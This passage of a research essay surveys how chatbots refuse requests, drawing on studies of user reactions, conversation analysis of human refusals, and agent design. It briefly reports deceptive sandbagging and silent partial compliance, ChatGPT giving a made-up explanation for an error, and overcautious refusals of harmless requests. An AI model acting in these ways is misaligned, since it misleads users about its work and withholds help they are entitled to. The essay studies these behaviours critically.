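In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic forbids what it calls "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a deliberately worse response while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, closely fits that description because it is deliberately vague and looks cooperative. Mowshowitz thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

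OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also favours announcing the omission, since it asks the model to explain briefly why it can't answer in full. The reward in safe-completion training only partly supports this rule. A transparent refusal raises the score for indirect helpfulness, but a high score for direct helpfulness is enough to earn a good reward. As Yuan and colleagues describe them, neither score specifically penalises failing to mention an omission. A model could therefore be rewarded for a smooth, general answer without disclosing that it is incomplete. GPT-5's sample reply shows that the training can produce answers that disclose omissions, but a developer who wants this every time would be wise to score disclosure separately.

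### The doctor's note, silently and openly

If a chatbot gave the man with the blank form silent partial help, it might reply: "Doctors' notes are usually short. They give the patient's name, the appointment date and the dates of absence, and they don't always mention the illness. Employers mainly want to know which days the note covers."

The reply doesn't refuse anything, so the man could easily conclude that the chatbot has no objection to the forgery and that forging a note is a minor matter. He could also conclude that he now knows everything he needs. The reply doesn't mention that his employer might ring the surgery to check, and he has no reason to suspect that the chatbot left anything out. Or he might decide that the chatbot misunderstood him or can't write letters, and try again with clearer instructions. The reply isn't especially safe either, because it helps him a little with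 the forgery and makes him more confident that the forgery will work.

The same reply would also fail an honest user. If the man really had been ill and had lost the original note, it would leave him copying out a list of dates when he should be asking the surgery for a replacement.

With announced partial help, the chatbot might reply, "Here's a message you could send your manager: 'I wasn't at work on Tuesday and I don't have a doctor's note. Could we count it as a day of unpaid leave?' I haven't written the note you asked for, because only a doctor who has seen you can do that." The man can use this message at once, whereas the considerate reply only offered to draft it. He also knows that the chatbot hasn't written the note, and he can object if he thinks it has misjudged him.

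A critic could object that this isn't partial compliance, because the man asked for a forged note and received no part of one. It wouldn't count as partial compliance under the coding scheme that Li and colleagues used, either. Partial help works best when a request, like the question about car theft, separates cleanly into general knowledge that a chatbot can share and operational detail that it should withhold. A forged note doesn't separate like this, because its whole purpose is to pass as a doctor's. The chatbot can help with part of the man's problem but can't fulfill any part of his request, so it needs the last of the three options in safe-completion training, a refusal with a reason and an alternative. For requests like his, supporters of partial help hold nearly the same position as people who want a plain no, except that they insist that the chatbot provide the alternative instead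 of just offering it.

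## Whether an AI's refusal counts as a social rejection

In the fourth view, a chatbot is an instrument that people operate with words, much as they operate a cash machine with buttons. Supporters of considerate refusals, plain refusals and partial help all assume instead that one party is answering another. A cash machine that can't pay out displays "insufficient funds" without a pause or an apology, and customers expect neither. They need to know what went wrong and what they can do about it.

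A chatbot designed on this view might show the man with the blank form a short notice: "Doctor's notes: not available. Available: message to manager, request for unpaid leave." The notice doesn't use "I", unlike the plain refusal, which was nearly as short but began with "I can't", as a person's would.

On this view, a chatbot has no self-image or relationship with the user that softening a refusal could protect. The user does have a self-image, but a refusal threatens it only if someone has considered the request and turned it down. Because no one has, the user may be annoyed, as by a locked door, but has no reason to feel snubbed.

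In *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, a University of Washington thesis, Okada (2024) follows the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who hold that a language model can't form intentions or take part in a shared activity, although its text makes it seem to. Okada also raises an ethical concern. She warns that people who treat these systems as human may trust them too much, and she wants designers to counteract that tendency. A refusal that began with "um" and "I'd love to" would encourage people to treat the system as human.

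### When only one side understands

Researchers who study conversation disagree about whether talking to a machine is conversation. Porcheron and colleagues (2018), who studied how people use Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, object to calling such products conversational because they think this confuses using a device during a conversation with having a conversation. Korbut (2023) sets out their argument in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* and then answers it.

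In human talk, a reply can settle what the previous turn counts as, which is what happened when the nephew accepted the coffee. Alexa once took an instruction as a question, but Porcheron and colleagues observe that users don't accept such reinterpretations from a device. They treat the reply as faulty output and try to fix it. By the same reasoning, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process and gets a refusal has found a fault in a safety filter and hasn't been accused of anything.

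Korbut disagrees. He analysed the openings of 100 calls to a Russian city's information line, where a chatbot answered by picking out keywords. Callers often skipped the greeting and the "could you tell me, please", and a typical caller said only "residence permit", as if typing into a search engine. But they still took turns with the chatbot and interpreted what it did. One woman asked for the clinic's phone number, heard nothing, asked for the public phone number, heard nothing again, and tried a simpler wording. The system always waited four seconds before replying, but she took the silences to mean that her wording was the problem.

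Korbut concludes that an exchange is a conversation if at least one party can understand every turn as part of a conversation, as the callers could. He doesn't think misunderstandings rule this out, since people misunderstand one another too.

A user can hear disapproval in an AI's "I can't help with that" when nobody has disapproved. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a Radboud University thesis, describes a decades-old experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people found meaning in a similar way. Participants believed they were trying out a new psychotherapy. They asked yes-or-no questions about personal matters, and the supposed therapist answered at random. Participants found the answers meaningful and often reported what the therapist had meant by them. Garfinkel regarded this as the ordinary way people make sense of talk, not as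 a delusion.

Korbut's definition doesn't settle whether a chatbot's refusal is a social rejection, because a person can understand a refusal without feeling rejected. (People also reword their searches when a search engine finds nothing useful, and few would call that a conversation.) One of his callers stayed silent until the chatbot had twice told him to speak, then grumbled to somebody nearby about having to talk to a "piece of iron" and wondered how to reach a human operator. He understood the chatbot, but he probably wouldn't have felt hurt if it had turned him down. Supporters of the fourth view can therefore accept that people converse with chatbots and still maintain that a chatbot's refusal isn't a social rejection.

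### Thanks and complaints

In Okada's own data, users behaved quite sociably. She collected 58 conversations from 45 people who used chatbots but didn't work or study in computing. They could discuss anything they liked with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Many greeted it, thanked it and said goodbye, and some told it "no worries" when it apologized. In 22% of the conversations, the user checked whether the system could do something before requesting it, for example by asking whether it knew anything about knitting. Okada calls these checks pre-requests and suggests that her users were protecting the chatbot's face.

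The knitting question has a simpler explanation. Someone who doesn't know what a system can do saves effort by asking first, and Okada herself lists pre-requests among the ways users explore a system's abilities. The thanks and the "no worries" are harder to explain this way, although they may be partly habit.

One of her users was also refused. The system wouldn't list restaurants within a mile, saying it had no access to real-time data. The user asked what counted as real-time data, and then why the system couldn't send historical data instead. Like the people in conversation analysts' recordings, this user expected a refusal to come with an adequate reason. But a person troubleshooting a printer would also want to know the reason, so the exchange is compatible with the fourth view.

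Erdal deliberately looked for friction in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models, and selected 24 in which users challenged an error over several turns. In the one that gives his thesis its title, a user wants a link to the driver page for a laptop and repeatedly gets the wrong one. The user complains to the chatbot, calling it a robot and "mister" in the same sentence. Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for something that people treat partly as a broken tool and partly as a person who should answer for their conduct.

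ChatGPT then replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked anything. Supporters of the fourth view can cite this exchange, because the user held ChatGPT to account as one would a person, and it produced something that only looked like an explanation.

Erdal chose these conversations because they contained complaints, so they can't show how common complaints are. They also concern errors rather than refusals. But they do show that the same user can treat a chatbot as a tool one moment and as a person the next. Erdal also describes a study by Pelikan and colleagues of a family playing with Cozmo, a toy robot. Within one minute, people returned its greeting, tested its reactions and handled it like any other object. When it failed to respond to a fist bump, a family member explained this as a refusal, saying "he doesn't want to".

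### Two reasons to dislike a refusal

Most research on how users receive refusals consists of ratings. A user who gives a bad rating may feel rejected or judged, or may only be dissatisfied at not getting the answer, as they would be if the website had crashed. If users only miss the answer, developers should work on alternatives and needn't worry much about tone, but if they feel rejected, tone matters even when the chatbot has nothing else to offer.

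Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: brief (with no reason given), factual, diverting and opinionated. They ran one study on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and another on requests its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked the diverting style.

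All four styles denied the request, so the missing answer can't explain the differences by itself. But the styles also differed in how much they told the user. A factual denial can explain the obstacle, and a diverting one can suggest something else to try. Participants may have preferred these styles for that information without caring how the chatbot treated them. The ratings also don't show whether participants felt socially rejected, because people can be frustrated by objects too, such as a jammed drawer.

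### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Much more data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train and test a classifier, which was right on 88% of the test replies, and then used it to classify the whole collection.

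His categories separate ethical grounds for refusal from technical ones, such as lacking access to live data. They also separate refusals from disclaimers, in which a model states a reservation but attempts the task anyway.

| Type of reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
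| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

(Ordinary answers win only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their comparisons end in a tie.)

Ethical refusals did worst, and Pasch suggests that users may find them overcautious, evasive or patronizing. His figures for disclaimers point to a simpler explanation, since users seem to tolerate a moral remark if they also get what they wanted. Ethical disclaimers, which raise a moral concern but come with an answer, won far more often than ethical refusals. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt, Pasch estimated that an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points compared with an ordinary answer, while an ethical refusal lowered it by 37.

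The gap between ethical and technical refusals may be weaker evidence that users feel judged than it appears, because although neither kind gives an answer, the answers users miss may not be equally valuable. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model says it has no live data, the other may well have made up a price, so users sometimes have good reason to prefer the refusal. If someone asks for a tasteless joke and one model refuses, the other can usually provide a real one. Pasch's ethical category also includes refusals that don't moralize, such as his example of a model that answers a question about hacking a computer with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request."

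Users were more accepting of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt, 7% when it didn't, and 15% when the prompt was about illegal activity. But the tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that received ethical refusals, and the unflagged prompts often involved harmless jokes or cheating in video games.

One explanation is that users judge an AI's refusal as they would a person's, by whether it was justified. Another is that both models are more likely to refuse a plainly harmful prompt, and a refusal is more likely to be preferred over another refusal than over an answer. Pasch compares flagged and unflagged prompts without separating them by whether the other model also refused, so either explanation could be right.

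Ethical refusals also did better when they were longer or more similar to the prompt, gaining 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length and 1.6 points per standard deviation of similarity. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals. Users may want more explanation when a refusal could reflect on them. However, some of the longer refusals probably also offered alternatives, which Pasch counted as part of the refusal.

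Pasch acknowledges that users' choices don't reveal their reasons. For her thesis, Okada also coded a sample of 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena and found no pre-requests, attempts to build rapport or questions about the model's feelings. If her small sample is typical, the site's visitors treat the models as products to test, yet they still choose refusals very rarely. That suggests they mostly dislike not getting an answer.

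An experiment with 599 people supports the same conclusion. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though the refusals didn't criticize anyone.

### Refusals in mental health support

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, and asked them to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The averages were close to the midpoint, at 3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals. Across both groups, participants rated the effects over the first few hours (3.49) as worse than the long-term effects (4.07). The team took its examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so a typical refusal might score higher.

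The interviews were much more emotional. One man said that when ChatGPT stopped talking to him about a subject, he felt "like I was losing a friend". Another participant, who had wanted its help in an online argument, thought of the chatbot as a tool and knew that safety rules had caused the refusal, but still felt "kind of betrayed". A person can therefore accept the fourth view's description of a chatbot and still feel rejected by one.

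A third user's story comes closest to separating the effect of being rejected from the effect of not getting an answer. He had told a chatbot that one drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, so the refusal didn't deprive him of an answer, but he still found it "infantilizing". He felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it.

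The professionals feared that such reactions would be worse in people who were already unwell. One thought that someone who felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The family member said almost the same thing about Cozmo, but much less was at stake.

Tang and colleagues attribute much of the harm to what happens before a refusal. Developers train chatbots to sound warm, and some users come to confide in them. One woman began having very personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent died in an accident. If a chatbot then switches to stock phrases, users may experience the change as a break in a relationship. Supporters of the fourth view reply that the product should have behaved like an instrument from the start. But many chatbots don't, and a refusal that reads like an error message will be more jarring in a product that is otherwise friendly.

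The interviews also reveal a weakness in the comparison with a locked door. One participant noticed that outright refusals sounded different from the rest of the chatbot, and regarded them as a message from the company. She had a point, because although nobody at the company had considered her particular request, people there had decided how the chatbot should handle requests like it. A user can reasonably feel rejected by the people who locked the door.

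Interviews with six users show that some people feel rejected when an AI refuses a request, including people who know they are talking to a machine. The interviews can't be used to estimate how often refusals hurt, because the users who gave them probably had stronger feelings about refusals than most.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

Tang and colleagues asked people how they had felt, so their interviews can distinguish rejection from a missing answer. Pasch's comparisons can't, and the denial styles that Wester and colleagues tested can only partly. A better experiment would vary how the AI treats the user when it refuses, while keeping the help the same.

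In one possible experiment, every participant asks for a doctor's note and gets the same finished message to their manager. Above that message, one group reads "I won't help you deceive your employer" and a second reads "I can't write doctor's notes". A third group instead sees a grey notice outside the chat that reads "Doctor's notes: not available". If all three groups give similar ratings, users mainly care about what they get. If the first group's ratings are lower than the other two groups', users mind being judged. If the third group's ratings are higher than the second's, users mind being turned down by something that speaks to them. Repeating the experiment without the message to the manager would show whether help matters more than tone.

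The experimenters would also have to ask about hurt feelings separately from usefulness. Zheng and colleagues did this when they compared five kinds of reply, using one scale for helpfulness, another for feeling blocked or annoyed, and a third for feeling bothered, hurt or distressed. However, the replies gave different amounts of help, and the participants only imagined wanting an answer.

Another useful measure is reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, found that direct feedback from a chatbot provoked more reactance than polite feedback. They studied attempts to change people's behaviour, not refusals, but a refusal that tells users how to behave could easily have the same effect.

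Finally, some participants should have used the same chatbot for months, because someone who opens a chatbot for the first time in an experiment has no relationship with it that a refusal could damage.

### From a coding tool to a person in distress

The fourth view is probably close to right about coding tools. A programmer whose coding agent won't delete a database needs to know which command it declined, what rule or setting stopped it, and how to authorize the command or do the job another way. An expression of regret would only add to the reading time. The studies here didn't test coding tools, but Chatbot Arena is a fair comparison, since its users also come for output and have no history with the models. Criticizing the user would be unwise even in this setting, since the person who called ChatGPT "mister" only wanted a laptop driver.

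Users of a general-purpose chatbot have more varied expectations. Okada's volunteers thanked it and forgave it, so some of them might find a curt notice odd or slightly rude. The man with the blank form could probably accept a curt reply, as long as it didn't call him a liar. Getting no help with his employer would leave him worse off, and judging by the evidence from Chatbot Arena, he would probably mind that more than the tone.

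When someone who is lonely or in distress comes to a chatbot for company, a refusal withholds that company, so a missing answer is also a kind of rejection. The woman whose parent had died has a disability and saves much of her energy for the people she can see. She said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". A list of available options would be a poor reply to her, even if every option were useful.

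Developers can't always tell these settings apart by product, because people bring all kinds of problems to the same chatbot. If the man asks only for a doctor's note, a short notice gives him most of the information he needs. If he adds that he spent the day in bed because he couldn't face anyone, the same notice would leave the more important part of his message unanswered.

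## Whether delay and hedging still signal a coming no

The man with the blank form learns of a chatbot's refusal only when he reads it, however it is worded. A friend's hesitation would probably have warned him a moment earlier, giving him a chance to drop or change the request before anyone said no. A designer who wants chatbots to decline as people do has to decide whether to copy that hesitation. The decision depends on how reliably hesitation signals a refusal between people, and on whether a chatbot's pauses and hedges carry the same information.

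### How long people wait before refusing

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) measured 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions in recorded telephone calls. People accepted in 123 cases and did not accept in 72. The most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. If refusals generally came late, the gap before them should usually have been longer.

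Refusals and acceptances differed mainly in their longest delays. A quarter of the refusals took more than about 700 milliseconds to reach their first word, compared with 9% of the acceptances. Acceptances were more common overall, so they still made up more than a third of the responses that took that long.

The result also depends on whether a response is timed from its first breath or its first word. The refused coffee invitation is one of their cases, though they call the speakers Rose and Bea, not Bella and Ann. Bea's first audible breath came after 151 milliseconds, but she didn't reach the word "that's" until 767 milliseconds, so she responded quickly but delayed the sentence. If the breath counts as the start, the typical refusal begins slightly earlier than the typical acceptance, because people who are about to refuse often breathe in first, sometimes while the other person is still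 talking.

Opening words predicted refusals better than silence did. "Well" began 29% of the refusals and 5% of the acceptances, and responses that began with it were refusals 78% of the time. Responses with no "well", "um" or audible in-breath at the start were refusals 21% of the time.

Kendrick and Torreira then separated what a response does from how the speaker builds it:

| Type of response | Example (spelling simplified) | Most common gap before the first word |
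|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | "What a good idea" | 275 ms |
| Qualified acceptance | "Yes, as far as I know?" | 500 ms |
| Padded refusal | "Um, no, I don't think so" | 325 ms |
| Flat refusal | "No no no no" | −50 ms (starts before the other person has finished) |

Hesitation therefore goes with hedging more than with refusing. After a gap of over 300 milliseconds, the answer usually comes with some reservation, whether it is a yes or a no. Flat refusals were the fastest responses of all, and some were generous. When Leslie offered her friend Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy cut in with "Oh Les for goodness sake" and said she didn't want anything. A chatbot that refuses plainly and at once is at least consistent with how people behave, since they don't pause before flat refusals either.

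### What listeners hear in a silence

Listeners start to doubt a speaker's willingness at about the length of silence where refusals begin to outnumber acceptances. In an experiment that Kendrick and Torreira describe, Felicia Roberts and colleagues played people staged phone calls in which one speaker makes a request, such as asking for a lift, and the other agrees after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the silence, the less willing the second speaker seemed. Roberts and Francis later tested gaps in steps of 100 milliseconds. Ratings did not change reliably between 200 and 700 milliseconds, then fell between 700 and 800.

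Those listeners gave their ratings after hearing the answer, so the ratings can't show what they expected during the silence. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, looked for expectations in the brain activity of 32 Dutch listeners. They took requests, invitations and similar turns from real phone calls and followed each with a silence of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds, then a "yes" or "no" from elsewhere in the recordings. They measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context badly.

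After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long gap, the difference disappeared. Listeners no longer favoured a yes, but a late yes didn't surprise them more than a late no did. A long silence therefore seems to make people less sure of a yes without leading them to expect a no.

Bögels and colleagues note that people also pause before lies and before answers they are unsure of. They open with the case of Rob Ford, then mayor of Toronto, who took eight seconds to answer yes when asked whether he had bought illegal drugs in the previous two years.

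A delay can even be a good sign if the person has already refused. *When delayed responses are productive* (2020) examined recordings of mediators and salespeople with potential clients, police negotiators with people in a suicidal crisis, and suicidal callers to emergency services. People who had been resisting sometimes paused just before they cooperated. The pause separated the new answer from the earlier refusal, which let them change their minds and save some face.

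Delay still signals a coming no in writing, but on a longer time scale. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, studied 329 text message exchanges and found that a reply to a request or invitation was much more likely to be a no if it took over a minute. So if a chatbot's delays don't signal a no, the reason can't simply be that it communicates in writing.

### What the other person does with the pause

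Even an unreliable warning is useful if the speaker who hears it can act on it. In 1984 the conversation analyst J. Davidson described "subsequent versions", in which speakers revise what they have just said after a silence. In one of her recordings, a woman tells her guests that they can both stay. Nobody answers for four-tenths of a second, so she guesses at an objection and removes it by adding that she has plenty of room. In another recording, from Stephen Levinson, a speaker suggests "coming here on the way", hears a very short silence and asks, "Or doesn't that give you enough time?" This gives the other person an excuse that they only have to agree with.

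Sometimes the person who wanted something is the one who states the refusal. In *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News*, Schegloff describes a call in which Charlie has to tell Ilene, who was apparently hoping for a lift, that he has cancelled a trip to Syracuse. Charlie mentions that Karen is going away for the weekend and that he doesn't really have a place to stay. Ilene then asks whether this means he isn't going.

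Schegloff thinks the speed of a "no" can steer someone who is guessing at bad news. At a dinner he analysed, a guest, Mike, suspects that something is wrong with the dessert and guesses that one host forgot it. The other host, Vivian, breaks off her own sentence to say no. Mike then guesses jello, which is bad but better than no dessert. The dessert was in fact oatmeal cookies. Schegloff suggests that the guesser can take a quick no to mean that the truth is less bad than the guess, and a slow no to mean that it is worse. He calls this a conjecture, since it rests mainly on one dinner.

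In all these cases, people reach the bad news in small steps, and each can respond to the other within about a second. A chatbot user can't do this because they send the whole request before the reply begins. The man with the form can edit his request and try again, but only after reading the refusal.

### Why a machine's pause means something else

Unlike a friend's hesitation over a request, a chatbot's delay depends largely on how long the answer is, how much the model reasons first and how busy the provider's servers are. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. For one set of repeated prompts, the median answer took 4.3 seconds, and the middle half took between 1.4 and 20.3 seconds. Refusals tend to be short, so they probably finish sooner than most answers. If users learned to read the timing at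 all, they might take a quick reply as a sign of refusal, although a reasoning model may also spend time deciding whether to help.

Spoken systems come closer to human timing, but their pauses are no more informative. Some robots wait for a fixed length of silence before treating the user's turn as finished. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tested a robot that instead predicted the ends of turns from patterns in human dialogue. In a study with 39 participants, it responded faster and interrupted less. With either method, the pause depends on how the robot detects the end of a turn, so a request for a forged note would get the same pause as a request for the time.

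*Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people like these agents to respond in about one second. When people take a second to answer each other, refusals outnumber acceptances. If users judged a voice assistant's timing as they judge a friend's, an assistant that answered at the speed they like would therefore always sound reluctant.

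Designers often cover the gap before a reply with "um" or "let me think". *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) compared a robot that stays silent before its main reply with one that uses a fixed filler and one that uses a short preface suited to the conversation. Such fillers can make a delay easier to accept, though *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites evidence that simple ones make a robot seem less intelligent. They also remove the warning that a refusal is coming. Between people, "well" predicts a refusal because they seldom say it before a yes. If a robot said "well" before every reply, users could not use the word to predict what came next.

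Users do read meaning into a chatbot's delays, but seldom the reluctance they would infer from a friend's. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each reply. The 2-second group rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than the slower groups did (6.1). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% thought the AI was deliberating. Others suspected a technical fault, such as a lost internet connection. The team did not list reluctance among the explanations, though tasks such as writing a slogan for a software company gave participants little reason to expect a refusal.

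The chatbot's role may affect how users interpret the wait. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots that display their "thinking". Users of an emotionally supportive chatbot felt it was pausing to think about them, while users of an expert chatbot saw the time as effort towards a better suggestion. A long wait before a refusal might make the refusal seem more considered, or more disappointing to someone who took the wait as a sign of care.

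Some designers may want to add a short pause before refusals to make them seem less abrupt. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that abruptness matters. Compar:IA sometimes showed visitors a stored answer almost instantly, while other visitors watched the same text appear as the model wrote it. The text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. The study didn't look at refusals separately, but people might also judge a ready-made refusal more harshly if it appears all at once.

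That supports displaying text gradually, but not making people wait. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones won no more votes. Each doubling of the wait also made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which only 22% did anyway. Tan and colleagues discuss "performative deliberation", in which an interface simulates hesitation and leads users to credit it with more thought than it gave. A staged pause before a refusal would similarly mislead users by implying a reluctance that the chatbot may not have, and they still couldn't use the pause to change the request.

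### Refusals that never say no

Hedges might seem to carry over to writing better than pauses do. People understand many refusals that don't include the word "no". In *Just Say No?*, Kitzinger and Frith (1999) used this fact to criticise rape-prevention courses that taught young women to refuse sex by saying "no" without giving excuses. In their focus groups with 58 school and university students, women said that a bare "no" felt rude or foolish, and that they would rather say they were ill or not ready yet.

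Conversation analysts' recordings show that people usually refuse indirectly. In one, a speaker offers to teach someone to program a computer, and the other person replies, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved." The first speaker answers that it's really interesting, which makes sense only as an attempt to change the other person's mind. Even a yes can count as a refusal. When someone answers a request to make a phone call with an unenthusiastic "yeah", the person asking waits briefly and then says "please". Parents in Aberdeen often left out the word "no" when they refused their four-year-olds. Kitzinger and Frith conclude that a man who claims not to have understood an indirect refusal is claiming ignorance of conventions that he uses himself.

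Kitzinger and Frith relied on women's descriptions of refusing sex, and knew of no research using recordings of real sexual refusals. They also repeat the claim that two-tenths of a second of silence is enough to suggest a refusal, but Kendrick and Torreira later found that gaps of about this length are normal before a yes. Neither point damages their main argument, which is based on how people respond to hedged answers.

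The argument still doesn't justify hedged refusals from a chatbot. It depends on both people using the same conventions for the same reasons, and chatbots also attach doubts and disclaimers to answers they go on to give in full. Suppose the man with the form reads, "Hmm, I'm not sure I'd be able to put together a doctor's note." He would recognise this as a refusal if it came from a friend, but if it came from a chatbot, he could reasonably take it as a statement about its abilities and upload a sample note to help.

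Kitzinger and Frith object to making women invent clearer refusals for men who already understand them. A user who misreads a chatbot, by contrast, isn't pretending to misunderstand and may have only the text to go on. The developer knows the rules behind the refusal and controls how the model words it, so the developer should be responsible for making it clear. Current models already leave hedges out of nearly all their refusals of harmful requests, and developers have good reason to keep it that way.

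### Other languages and conventions

Hedged refusals would probably cause the most trouble for people reading in a second language. A reader who takes "I don't think I can make it" literally sees only doubt and misses that the speaker has decided to decline. Language teachers produce guides such as CARLA's partly because learners can't always work out these conventions from grammar and vocabulary.

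Timing is also an unreliable sign of a coming no when second-language speakers talk to an AI. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) found that they took 0.61 seconds on average to start speaking after an AI's turn, compared with 0.32 seconds after a person's, probably because the AI's turns were longer and contained more information. A voice assistant that treated a late answer as reluctance would misjudge people who were only working out what it had said.

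The link between delay and an unwelcome answer seems to exist in many languages. Roberts and colleagues replicated their finding about willingness with Italian and Japanese listeners. In the ten-language study by Stivers and colleagues, disconfirming answers came later on average, though Bögels and colleagues note that the difference was statistically significant in only seven of the languages.

The wording that delays a refusal varies by language. In Japanese, the verb and its negative ending normally come last, so a speaker can hold back the no until the end or leave the sentence unfinished. English speakers usually have to say no earlier, so they put "well" and words of thanks before it. A chatbot that copied the English pattern into Japanese could sound odd without being any clearer. Developers can adapt the polite wording to each language, as long as one clause states plainly what the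 chatbot won't do.

### Warning the user before the work starts

Designers can give users a chance to change a request before it fails, as a pause does in conversation, even though they can't give users a meaningful pause. This chance matters little in an ordinary chat, where a refusal takes only a few seconds of the user's time, but much more when an AI agent works alone on a long task. Tan and colleagues expect some agents to return results minutes or hours later, and suggest that the length of a delay may then matter less than how it fits into the user's work.

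Suppose the man asks an agent to fill in the company's absence form, email his manager and attach a doctor's note. If the agent waits until the end to report that it didn't make the note, his manager may already have an email that mentions an attachment. The agent could instead say before starting, "I can fill in the form and write to your manager, but I can't make a doctor's note. Should I send the form without one, or ask for unpaid leave?"

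This warns the man, like the friend's hesitation, but is better in one respect because it tells him exactly which part is the problem. He has still been refused, but nothing has gone wrong yet and he can change his plan. The agent has already decided about the note, so it isn't asking for information to help it decide, as it would with a clarifying question.

Agents can't foresee every obstacle, and users would soon tire of a list of restrictions before every task. A warning about forgery would insult someone who had never asked for a forgery. An agent should therefore mention only the limits that affect the current request, and only when finding out later would leave the user worse off. If it meets an unexpected limit halfway through, it should tell the user before taking any step that depends on the part it has to leave out.

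A warning could come even earlier, as a notice beside the text box while the man was typing, so that he could delete the request without sending it. This is the closest match to a friend's wary look, but the company would have to analyse what people type before they send it, and many users would object. Visible reasoning is less intrusive. Compar:IA shows a reasoning model's working in a panel above the answer, where a user might see a refusal coming and stop it, but only by reading the panel closely.

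Long tasks also involve delays that have nothing to do with refusing. *Managing Delays in Human-Robot Interaction* (Pelikan and Hofstetter, 2023) uses conversation analysis to study how a robot should handle unavoidable delays. For an agent working on the man's absence form, a useful status message would distinguish "The company's website is slow" from "I've stopped because the form requires a doctor's note," since only the second needs a decision from him.

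## What reasons an AI can truthfully give

People who decline a request usually give a reason, and current models do too in more than three quarters of their refusals of harmful requests. But a chatbot can't truthfully give the friend's reason, being on probation at work, or Ann's, her advertisement in the paper, so its designers have to work out which reasons it can give.

### Excuses and justifications

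Scott and Lyman divide accounts into excuses and justifications. Someone who gives an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies being fully responsible for it, while someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad. For example, a soldier who has killed in combat gives an excuse if he says he was obeying orders, and a justification if he says the dead were enemies who deserved it.

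People use both excuses and justifications to explain refusals. The friend who mentions being on probation is making an excuse, while a friend who answers "I don't fake documents" is justifying the refusal, which makes the man look wrong for asking.

This helps explain why, as Heritage found, people mostly decline by citing circumstances or inability. When Ann says she has to stay near the phone, she doesn't imply that Bella's company is unwelcome. Bella couldn't have known about the advertisement, so she wasn't wrong to ask, and both of them can treat the refusal as bad luck.

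The excuse can have this effect even if it isn't true. Scott and Lyman observe that "family problems" will answer almost any awkward question, from why someone is drinking so much to why they haven't married. A person may give this answer without believing it, because everyone knows that family problems are upsetting, and the questioner will probably stop asking.

A false excuse can also make things worse if the listener sees through it. Scott and Lyman cite an ethnography of a Mexican family in which a husband came home with red marks on his shirt and blamed paint from work. His wife said she could understand that a man is never satisfied with one woman, but she couldn't stand being taken for a fool. A user who has watched a chatbot write dozens of letters may feel much the same when it says it isn't able to write the next one.

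One practical objection to a chatbot making the polite excuses that friends forgive in each other is that users depend on it for information about what it can do. A false excuse leads them to look for the wrong solution. A man who believes that a chatbot can't write letters may stop using it for letters, whereas Bella loses nothing by believing in an imaginary advertisement.

### Three meanings of "I can't"

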